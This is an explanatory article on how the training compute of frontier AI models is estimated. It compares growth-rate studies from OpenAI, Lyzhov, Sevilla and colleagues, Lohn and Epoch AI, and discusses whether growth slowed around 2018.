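# How fast the compute used to train frontier AI models grew before and after 2022

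## What is training compute, and how is its growth measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in an artificial intelligence model's final training run. A model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer repeatedly feeds it huge amounts of data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train (a 3 followed by 23 zeros).

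Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and compute is easier to count than most other ingredients of progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) studied compute rather than data or algorithms for that reason. Estimates usually show the training compute of the largest models growing by a factor of four to five each year. It is harder to determine whether that rate rose, fell or stayed the same after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the result depends on the method for estimating each model's compute, the models included and the number of years covered.

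Most long-run estimates come from a single research organisation, Epoch AI, whose database has large gaps. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database have a figure for training compute, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

### What the count includes

Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is a rate: FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The V100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. Training compute relates to that number roughly as the length of a trip relates to a car's top speed. (Older papers write "FLOPS" for both the rate and the count, and the reader has to work out which one they mean.)

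A company's total computing capacity is a rate too. It is the combined capacity of all the chips the company can use, often measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Only part of the total goes into any one training run, and much of the rest goes into inference, which means running finished models for users. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, cited a 2019 estimate by Nvidia that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work. These quantities can also grow at different rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put one year's growth at 2.6-fold for computing capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents.

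Counting only the final run leaves out the failed attempts and small experiments that come before it. Sevilla and colleagues left these out because papers often don't report them. In one project that Patterson and colleagues point to, exploratory work used about as much compute as the final training.

Regulators count training compute differently from researchers. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must also include the compute they use to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer's legal declaration and a researcher's estimate for the same model could therefore differ even if both are correct.

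### Two direct estimates

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) warns that training compute figures are always estimates, and that practices differ widely from paper to paper. There are two main ways to estimate training compute.

One way is to count the operations. In a dense language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or a piece of a word), and the usual approximation is:

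training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate total of operations per parameter per token in the two passes that the computer makes through the network. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters, which takes about four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations because each layer needs two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size, one for how the error depends on the layer's parameters and one for how it depends on the layer's inputs.

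GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion, more exactly), and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. So:

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes the same calculation in an appendix. The calculation leaves out attention, the operation by which the network relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute.

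A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a result 31 times too high. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model learns from its own attempts. In the setup of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), its multiplier is 8 or 10 because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

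The other way is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, mostly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 V100 chips running for 14.8 days (about 1.28 million seconds) at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s each, which is 20% of peak. Multiplying these figures again gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The example shows how the method works but is a poor check on the total, because OpenAI supplied both the total and the measured speed.

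Utilisation is also the method's weak point. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. An outsider who knew the chips and training time for GPT-3 but assumed a utilisation in that range would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information to do so.

Where developers publish enough detail for both methods, the two estimates can be close. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, and 8.4 × 10²³ from the parameter and token counts. In early 2022, when more of the important models came with a detailed paper, Sevilla and colleagues expected most estimates in their dataset to be right within a factor of about two.

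Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform 16-bit operations much faster. Some of the measured growth in training compute therefore comes from developers switching to less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chips perform more FLOP in the same time.

### Estimating closed models from their test scores

The developers of several leading models publish neither the parameter count nor the hardware. For some of these models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimates by this method are 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's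 GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. This accuracy is decent for a method that uses only test scores, but the test had only seven comparisons, and five of the seven estimates were too high. All seven comparisons involved models with published training details, and the relationship between compute and test scores may be different for closed models.

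Estimating compute from benchmark scores also makes growth look faster than it was. Training algorithms improve, so a newer model can reach a given score with less compute, and a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the newer model's compute. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering. This bias is a worse problem for measuring growth than random errors, which scatter points around the trend line, because it raises the newest points.

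Epoch AI gives every record a confidence label that represents a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A hardware estimate with an assumed utilisation usually still counts as Confident, but it may drop to Likely if the number format is also unknown, which can change the result fourfold. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of Speculative because the inputs came from secondhand reports. GPT-4's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the full Speculative range would run from about two times GPT-3's compute to about two thousand times. The real uncertainty is surely narrower, since the labels are broad categories and Epoch AI doesn't calculate a range for each model.

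Developers can estimate training compute much more accurately than outsiders can, because they know the inputs. The EU guidelines call for developers' figures to be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

### From estimates to a growth rate

Suppose compute multiplies by the same factor every year. Its logarithm then rises by the same amount every year, and a plot of the logarithm against time is a straight line. Researchers fit such a line to the models' release dates and compute estimates:

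log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (time in years)

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year (OOM/year), where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 ÷ b, since 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. Different authors report different ones of these, so a conversion table helps:

| Growth rate (×/year) | OOM/year | Doubling time (months) | Total growth over four years |
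|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 12.0 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 | 81-fold |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 256-fold |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 | 625-fold |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 10,000-fold |

Small differences in the first two columns make large differences in the last one, so rounding can cause large errors. Sevilla and colleagues reported one of their trends as 0.7 OOM/year with a doubling time of 5.6 months. The rounded slope gives a growth rate of 5×/year, but the doubling time gives 4.4×/year.

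Researchers usually calculate the confidence interval around a slope with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from the list of models, allowing repeats, refit the line, and do this about a thousand times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes form a 90% interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 in each round, to account for error in the compute estimates. A bootstrap cannot account for models missing from the data.

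Errors in compute estimates distort the measured growth rate only if they change over time, as the error from improving algorithms does. If every estimate is twice the true value, the growth rate stays the same.

### Which models to include

Epoch AI's broadest sample for these trends is its set of notable models. A model qualifies if it meets at least one of the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*: state-of-the-art performance, more than 5,000 citations (1,000 in earlier versions), more than a million monthly users, a high training cost, or historical significance. The sample is large, but it mixes cheap academic models with the most expensive commercial ones, so its trend can change for reasons unrelated to the largest training runs.

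Compute for notable language models can grow faster than compute for the largest runs if the typical model is catching up. Suppose the largest runs grow 4×/year, and the typical notable language model starts with a thousandth of their compute and reaches a tenth of it five years later. Its compute relative to the largest runs grows by a factor of 100 over five years, or about 2.5×/year, so the fitted line for notable language models would show about 10×/year. Something like this seems to have happened. Epoch AI measured 9.5×/year for notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024, but only about 5×/year for the ten largest after they caught up with the rest of the field around 2020.

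Frontier models are those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. This rule excludes low-compute models but leaves enough data points to fit a line. One of Epoch AI's pages uses the top five instead, but the exact number has little effect. When Epoch AI varied it from 5 to 20, the growth rate for 2010 to May 2024 only moved between 5.2 and 5.4×/year. The kind of rule matters far more. Epoch AI's older definition, which selected models that used far more compute than the average model of their time, gave 3.7×/year on the same data.

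The strictest sample includes only record runs, meaning training runs larger than every earlier run of known size. It comes closest to measuring the size of the largest run. But record runs are few, and one unusually large project can set a record that stands for years and hides growth among smaller runs. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting lines to record-setting models for this reason. In their data for 2015 to 2022, two systems that the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were enough to make the trend noticeably slower. Estimation error also matters more in this sample, because an overestimate can create a false record and an underestimate can hide a real one.

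### Why short periods give shaky rates

The effect of a single bad estimate depends heavily on the length of the period. Take the simplest possible growth rate, from one model at the start and one at the end:

growth rate = (end compute ÷ start compute)^(1 ÷ years)

If the compute estimate at the end of a two-year period is off by a factor of 2.2, the average error of the benchmark method, the annual growth rate is off by the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5. True growth of 4× per year could then be measured as 5.9× or 2.7×. Over ten years, the same error changes the rate by only the tenth root of 2.2, or about 1.08, so 4× per year would be measured as 4.3× or 3.7×.

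The four years since ChatGPT's release fall in between, with an error of about 22%. A growth rate of 4× per year could therefore come out as 3.3× or 4.9×, a wider spread than the usual "four to five times a year". Fitting a line through many models reduces the error if the models' individual errors are independent, but the period has only a handful of very large runs, and several of those are estimated from partial information, so there isn't much to average over.

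## How fast did training compute grow before ChatGPT?

Estimates of how fast training compute grew before ChatGPT differ widely, even though the studies used many of the same models. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gave the best-known early estimate, a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 11.5×/year. That is more than twice today's usual figure of 4–5×/year. Three years later, another researcher found that growth in the largest runs had almost stopped. In early 2022, a much bigger study estimated growth at 4.3×/year for most models and 2.3×/year for the largest.

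### OpenAI's estimate for 2012 to 2017

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate it. The earliest is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularised deep learning in 2012. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems of late 2017. (Later authors usually give the period as 2012 to 2018, but the chart has no systems from 2018. Some also give the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure in an earlier version of the post that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes.)

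The post measures compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days to train, and AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much. That is about 18 doublings in the 61 months between the two publications, or one every 3.4 months or so. The line through all 15 points gives the same doubling time.

Amodei and Hernandez aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, two methods gave similar results. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the hardware method gave 0.0058. Google's 2016 translation system was harder to estimate. Its production version trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version but went through the data once instead of ten times, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied the research version's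 compute by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Errors of this size can't explain the high growth rate. Even if the AlphaGo Zero estimate were three times too high, the true rate over those five years would still be above 9× per year.

In 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years (1.4×/year) until 2012. The older estimates are meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but a tenfold error spread over half a century changes the annual rate very little. The acceleration around 2012 seems to be the only undisputed finding in this literature.

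### Did growth stall after 2017?

In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 (10×/year), but less than once between 2018 and 2021 (under 1.3×/year). To match the old trend, a new run would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

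Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's finding by noting that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which came 31 months earlier. That is growth of about 1.2× per year.

A ratio of 1.5 is smaller than the likely error in either estimate. In the 2022 dataset described below, AlphaGo Zero ranks above GPT-3 and keeps the record until August 2021. The estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, mattered even more. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times GPT-3's compute, which would have roughly continued the trend. But DeepMind's paper describes 12 agents, each training on 32 of Google's chips for 44 days, which works out to at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

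The stall in compute for the largest training runs therefore seems real, though its exact size is uncertain. In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim could list only three systems that had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero: AlphaStar, GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena.

It looks so severe partly because AlphaGo Zero is an awkward place to start. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master used over ten times the compute of any earlier model. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the growth rate up to GPT-3 depends heavily on which of OpenAI's 15 systems comes first:

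- from AlexNet (September 2012), 5.7×/year
- from Google's translation system (September 2016), 2.8×/year
- from AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), about 1.2×/year

Lohn and Musser (2022) gave a milder picture in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's trend line. The line implied that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would take about 20,000 petaflop/s-days to train, 5.5 times as much as GPT-3 took. They still described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, and thought that a slowdown might have begun since.

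This is consistent with Lyzhov's stall because the line runs through the middle of the points. Traced back to October 2017, it passes through about 36 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero took some 1,700. A model can therefore be close to the line and still be hundreds of times smaller than the earlier trend in record runs would have required.

By the end of 2021, training compute had clearly fallen behind the trend line, which had passed a million petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser compared the trend with a trillion-parameter model that Nvidia had described but not trained. Training it would have taken 42,000 petaflop/s-days, and even if Nvidia had released it in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the line.

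### Three eras from 1952 to 2022

Sevilla and colleagues collected compute estimates for 123 systems, far more than anyone before them. Their criteria for including a system resembled those for notable models, except that they relied on their own judgement for papers from 2020 onward, which had not had time to collect citations. They dropped five systems with unusually low compute and fitted three separate trends to the rest. The growth rates in the table are converted from the doubling times.

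| Trend | Period | Models | Doubling time in months (95% CI) | Growth rate, ×/year (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, all models | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 (1.3–1.6) |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 (2.5–6.9) |
| Large-scale models | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |

Until 2010, training compute grew at about the speed of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The growth came mostly from researchers using better computers as they became available. The date when this changed is a judgment call. Many people start the deep learning era with AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because researchers were already training neural networks on graphics chips before AlexNet. Starting in 2012 instead hardly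 changes the later growth rate.

The wide interval for regular-scale models is probably a mistake. The same row of the paper's main table ends the trend at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is far too low for a trend that doubles every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. Two other tables in the paper end it at 2 × 10²² FLOP, which fits. Some of the row's numbers appear to come from a separate fit to 2010–2016. One of those two other tables gives a doubling time of 5.6 months with an interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months, or 3.8 to 5.1×/year, which is likely the better guide. Epoch AI later rounded the result to 4×/year.

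The growth rate for large-scale models is uncertain. An alternative fit in the same paper, using 19 models from 2016 onward, gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months. This interval corresponds to growth of 1.4 to 2.9× per year.

Growth also differed by field. Training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models (5.7×/year, from 36 models) and every 6.0 months for vision models (4×/year, from 25 models). The estimate for the 13 game-playing systems is too uncertain to rule out a decline.

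### Which models count as large-scale?

The 2.3×/year figure depends on which models belong to the large-scale group, and Sevilla and colleagues first picked these by eye. They looked at the chart, marked the models that seemed to stand apart from the rest, and only then looked for a statistical rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule uses a Z-score, which measures how far a model lies above or below its contemporaries:

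Z = (log compute of the model − mean log compute of models from around the same time) ÷ their standard deviation

A model published after 2016 counts as large-scale if its Z-score is above 0.76.

The threshold is low, because about 22% of cases in a normal distribution lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the paper's fits for 2016 to 2022, 20 of the 83 models (24%) passed it. The rule would therefore produce a large-scale group of about this size even if all the models belonged to a single population with a wide spread. It makes the selection repeatable, but it can't show that the largest models were a separate kind of project.

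The slower growth still appears when the threshold is lowered. Lowering it to 0.6 increases the group from 20 models to 26 and leaves the growth rate at 2.2×/year, while lowering it to 0.54 increases the group to 32 and reduces the rate to 2.0×/year. However, Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Nvidia's language model Megatron-LM, that could reasonably go on either side of the line, and that is a lot for a group of this size.

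One of the two main reasons given for treating large-scale and regular-scale models as separate trends is that training compute for regular-scale models kept growing at about the same pace, doubling every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the data are also compatible with a single unchanged trend. If the large-scale models stay in the sample after 2016, the doubling time is 6.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 10.0.

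Training compute also grew because, from 2016, some companies spent much more on single projects than earlier trends would have predicted. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. GPT-3 is the newest of the three but has the lowest estimate, which could mean that AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive and did not start a steady new trend.

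Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between regular-scale and large-scale models. They also listed the three eras among the paper's "more speculative" contributions in their summary of it.

### A jump in scale, then slower growth

Training compute for the largest models jumped in late 2015, then grew 2.3×/year. This large-scale trend starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go-playing system. Sevilla and colleagues say in their abstract that the new models used 10 to 100 times the compute of the older trend, but in their conclusion they say 100 to 1,000 times. Their fitted lines show an even larger gap of about 1,300-fold at the start of 2016, with the large-scale line at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the regular-scale line at 3 × 10¹⁸. At 4.3×/year, regular-scale models would have needed about five years to grow that much.

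The jump also appears in OpenAI's older figures. The largest pre-2016 system for which OpenAI published a calculation is Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from December 2015, which used about 0.3 petaflop/s-days. Compute grew only about 3.4×/year from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2. Nine months later, Google's translation system used roughly 79 petaflop/s-days, about 260 times as much as Deep Speech 2. AlphaGo Zero used about 20 times as much as the translation system. The translation estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, but that would still leave an increase of more than 80-fold in under a year. So the well-known 11.5×/year figure seems to average several years of moderate growth with two years of much faster growth.

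After that, regular-scale models began to catch up with the largest ones. By early 2022, the large-scale line had reached 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the regular-scale line 2 × 10²², so the gap had shrunk from about 1,300-fold to 30-fold. Growth from the regular-scale line in 2010 (7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP) to the large-scale line in 2022 (8 × 10²³ FLOP in the main table) averages about 5.6× per year. This is faster than either trend alone because it includes the jump from one line to the other.

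The slowdown is less clear among record-setting models. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train these models doubled every 7.2 months (3.2×/year) from 2009 to 2016. From 2016 to 2022, it doubled every 7.5 months (3.0×/year), nearly the same rate, if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded. With those two included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table but a year in its text. Each fit uses fewer than ten models, so the evidence that growth slowed among record-setting models depends largely on the two AlphaGo models, both from the same company.

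Sevilla and colleagues list several plausible causes of the slowdown, if it was real, but do not choose between them. A worldwide chip shortage began in 2020, and in 2021 some graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and splitting them across many took specialist engineers. Budgets may have reached a limit. Companies may also have trained larger models and kept them secret, in which case growth may not have slowed at all.

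### Why the estimates disagree

Sevilla and colleagues refitted their data over the period of OpenAI's chart and over the years that followed to find out why their result differed from OpenAI's. The table gives the growth rates in ×/year, with the number of models in brackets.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 9.5 (31) | 6.3 (24) | 16 (7, from September 2015) |
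| December 2017 to February 2022 | 6.3 (62) | 7.2 (47) | 2.6 (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 4.3 (93) | 4.3 (72) | 2.2 (19, from September 2015) |

Over the same years as OpenAI's chart, training compute across all models grew 9.5×/year, close to OpenAI's 11.5. Heim had found the same pattern a few months earlier with a smaller dataset, in which compute grew 10×/year up to the end of 2017 but 3.8×/year over the whole period from 2012 to mid-2021. Amodei and Hernandez therefore made no obvious mistake, but the period they measured ended right at the top of the jump. Their small sample also hid how uncertain the rate was. Even with 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI had, the 95% interval runs from 3.8 to 20×/year.

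In the table's first column, growth was 9.5×/year in the earlier period and 6.3×/year in the later one, but only 4.3×/year over the two together. The combined rate is lower because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, pulled up by AlphaGo Zero and related models, and the later line starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, because many of the models that came next used much less compute. This 20-fold drop lowers the slope of a single line fitted to the whole decade. The drop comes entirely from which models are in the sample on either side of the break, not from any company cutting its compute by that much. A growth rate measured over a few years can therefore be misleading when the mix of models is changing.

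Lyzhov's result differs from the other two because it covers only the largest runs and starts just after the jump. The nearest equivalent in the table is the large-scale rate after December 2017, 2.6×/year with an interval of 1.8 to 4.7. That is faster than the near-standstill Lyzhov found but far below OpenAI's rate. The large-scale estimate also includes some very large models from the second half of 2021, which appeared too late for Lyzhov to count.

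The remaining disagreement is about whether to draw one trend line or two. A single line shows growth in training compute slowing after 2017, while two lines show most of the field continuing as before and a few rich companies jumping ahead, then increasing their compute more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two lines because OpenAI's single trend had failed to predict training compute after 2017 and because spending on the largest models seemed to break with the past. Two lines do describe the jump better, but the large-scale line rests on fewer than 20 models and a boundary they drew by eye. Epoch AI later replaced that boundary with the simpler top-ten rule, which gives a faster growth rate for the years before 2022.

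## Had growth at the frontier already slowed before 2022?

Growth at the frontier seems to have slowed before 2022, probably around 2018. Estimates of how much it slowed depend on two unusual models and on the shape of the line researchers fit to the data.

A slowdown before 2022 would matter because it would change the baseline for judging growth after ChatGPT's release. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 5×/year since November 2022. That is more than double the 2.3×/year that Sevilla and colleagues measured for large-scale models from late 2015 to early 2022, so growth would seem to have sped up. But Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models grew 6.9×/year from 2010 to June 2020, and 5×/year is a slowdown from that rate. Over four years, compute would grow 28-fold at 2.3×/year and about 2,270-fold at 6.9×/year.

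Much of the gap comes from the starting dates. The higher figure starts with the small experiments of 2010 and includes the jump in scale from 2015 to 2017. The lower figure covers only models already at the larger scale.

### The first test for a bend

In early 2022, Lohn and Musser argued that training compute could not keep growing at the pace of the 2010s for long. Nearly two years later, Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) looked for signs of a slowdown in Epoch AI's data. It included only models trained with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. (Epoch AI later described this rule as "within 10%" of the record, which would be far stricter.) *Scaling AI* then compared a straight line through these models with a line that bends once.

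A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. Lohn therefore compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. On the scale Lohn gives, a difference below 2 means nothing and a difference of 5 to 10 is strong evidence. The bent line scored 32 lower than the straight one.

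Lohn doesn't give the growth rates or say when growth slowed. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Epoch AI places the slowdown Lohn describes after about 2017.

The 10% rule is sensitive to outliers. If the data include AlphaGo Zero, the threshold for inclusion rises in October 2017 to a tenth of that system's compute and stays there until another model sets a new record in August 2021. Models from those years that fall below the threshold are excluded, even if they were among the largest of their time. A top-ten rule avoids most of this problem because an outlier takes up only one of the ten places.

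Lohn also pointed to OpenAI's GPT series, in which the gaps between releases grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. This is weaker evidence, since a company can release models less often and make each step bigger. GPT-4 came 2.8 years after GPT-3 and used about 67 times as much compute, or growth of 4.5×/year. Still, growth across the whole series seems to have slowed. Epoch AI measured 10.9×/year across five flagship GPT models and noted that a slowing trend would fit them better, but the 90% interval for that growth rate runs from 4.0 to 62.6.

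### Epoch AI's re-analysis

In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the top-ten rule and 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 study. A single straight line fitted to the frontier models gives growth of 5.3×/year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The interval is narrow partly because the calculation assumes that one line describes the whole period.

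Epoch AI then tried three other shapes. The first was a line with a bend, as in Lohn's test. The second was a line with a jump, made of two segments that don't have to meet. The third was a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising. For the bend and the jump, Epoch AI chose the break date with the best BIC score among those that left at least ten models on each side.

The hyperbolic curve scored 37 to 39 points worse than the straight line, so steadily accelerating growth describes the frontier up to May 2024 poorly. Both kinds of break did better than the straight line in every bootstrap sample. The table gives the four fits, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

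| Sample | Shape | Break date | Growth after the break, ×/year | BIC advantage over a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Bend | January 2018 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 21 |
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Jump | August 2018 | 4.8 (3.8–6.0) | 19 |
| With them | Bend | January 2018 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 38 |
| With them | Jump | June 2018 | 4.4 (3.7–5.3) | 44 |

Epoch AI prefers the first row, a slowdown to 4.2×/year. The break date is loose, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. (The article calls this an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table. Several of its other intervals have the same problem.)

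Epoch AI's tables call the line with a bend "discrete acceleration", which can mislead because the slope for frontier models falls at the bend. The label seems to cover any change of slope, since the same row appears in the table for all notable models, where the slope after the bend is higher than the overall slope.

The BIC evidence for a break is strong, but the evidence from cross-validation is much weaker. Cross-validation fits each trend line to nine-tenths of the models and measures its error on the remaining tenth. Without the AlphaGo systems, the average squared error is 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the bend and 0.54 for the jump, so including a break barely helps to predict the compute of the left-out models. However, those models come from the whole period, and a straight line can predict well in the middle of the data while giving the wrong slope for the last few years.

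A later analysis by Epoch AI fitted a line starting in 2018 and found nearly the same growth rate, 4.17×/year (3.7 to 4.6 from the 10th to the 90th percentile). The rate was about the same for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. This analysis comes from the same organisation as the earlier one and uses largely the same models, so it mostly shows that the 4.2×/year figure doesn't depend on exactly where the bend is placed.

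Training compute for notable models as a whole shows no clear slowdown. It grew 4.1×/year from 2010 to May 2024, and Epoch AI found no trend that reliably fit the data better than constant exponential growth. Compute for the largest models grew faster than for notable models overall earlier in the 2010s, but after about 2018 the two grew at similar rates.

### Why two Go-playing systems matter so much

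AlphaGo Master beat top professional Go players 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero followed in October and beat AlphaGo Master in 89 of 100 games. AlphaGo Zero used nearly all of its compute to play games against itself.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. It started with random moves and used no human games. Before each move, it searched possible continuations in 1,600 simulations, each of which normally needed one pass through the neural network. The finished games became training data. The network learned to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the winner of each game, which made the next round of searches stronger.

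The final version trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games. A typical game has about 250 moves, according to *AlphaGo Zero*, an online analysis of the system. If the final version used the same 1,600 simulations per move as the smaller version for which Silver and colleagues give that number, the self-play took:

29 million games × 250 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.2 × 10¹³ forward passes

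The learning itself used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. A forward and a backward pass together cost about as much as three forward passes, so learning took:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ forward passes

Self-play therefore used roughly 600 times as much compute as learning did. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days in total by OpenAI's figures, so learning would account for about 3. Google's translation system had used about 79 the year before, so AlphaGo Zero would not have set a record if researchers counted only the compute for learning.

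Epoch AI left both systems out of its preferred fit because they spent most of their compute on simulated games, which makes them poor examples of modern machine learning. This is reasonable for measuring the trend that led to today's language models. But the self-play was part of the training run, and the usual definition of training compute includes it. The exclusion is also harder to defend now that developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, since those models generate much of their own training data too. Excluding AlphaGo Zero for this reason would mean also excluding part of the compute of many recent models.

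Whether to include the two AlphaGo systems matters less than it appears from the 3.3×/year figure. Both systems appeared in 2017, just before the break. If the fitted line bends at the break, its two segments have to meet there, so two very high points just before it pull the meeting point up, making the early segment steeper and the later one flatter. If the line can jump instead, the later segment can start lower, and estimated growth after the break is 4.4×/year even with both systems included.

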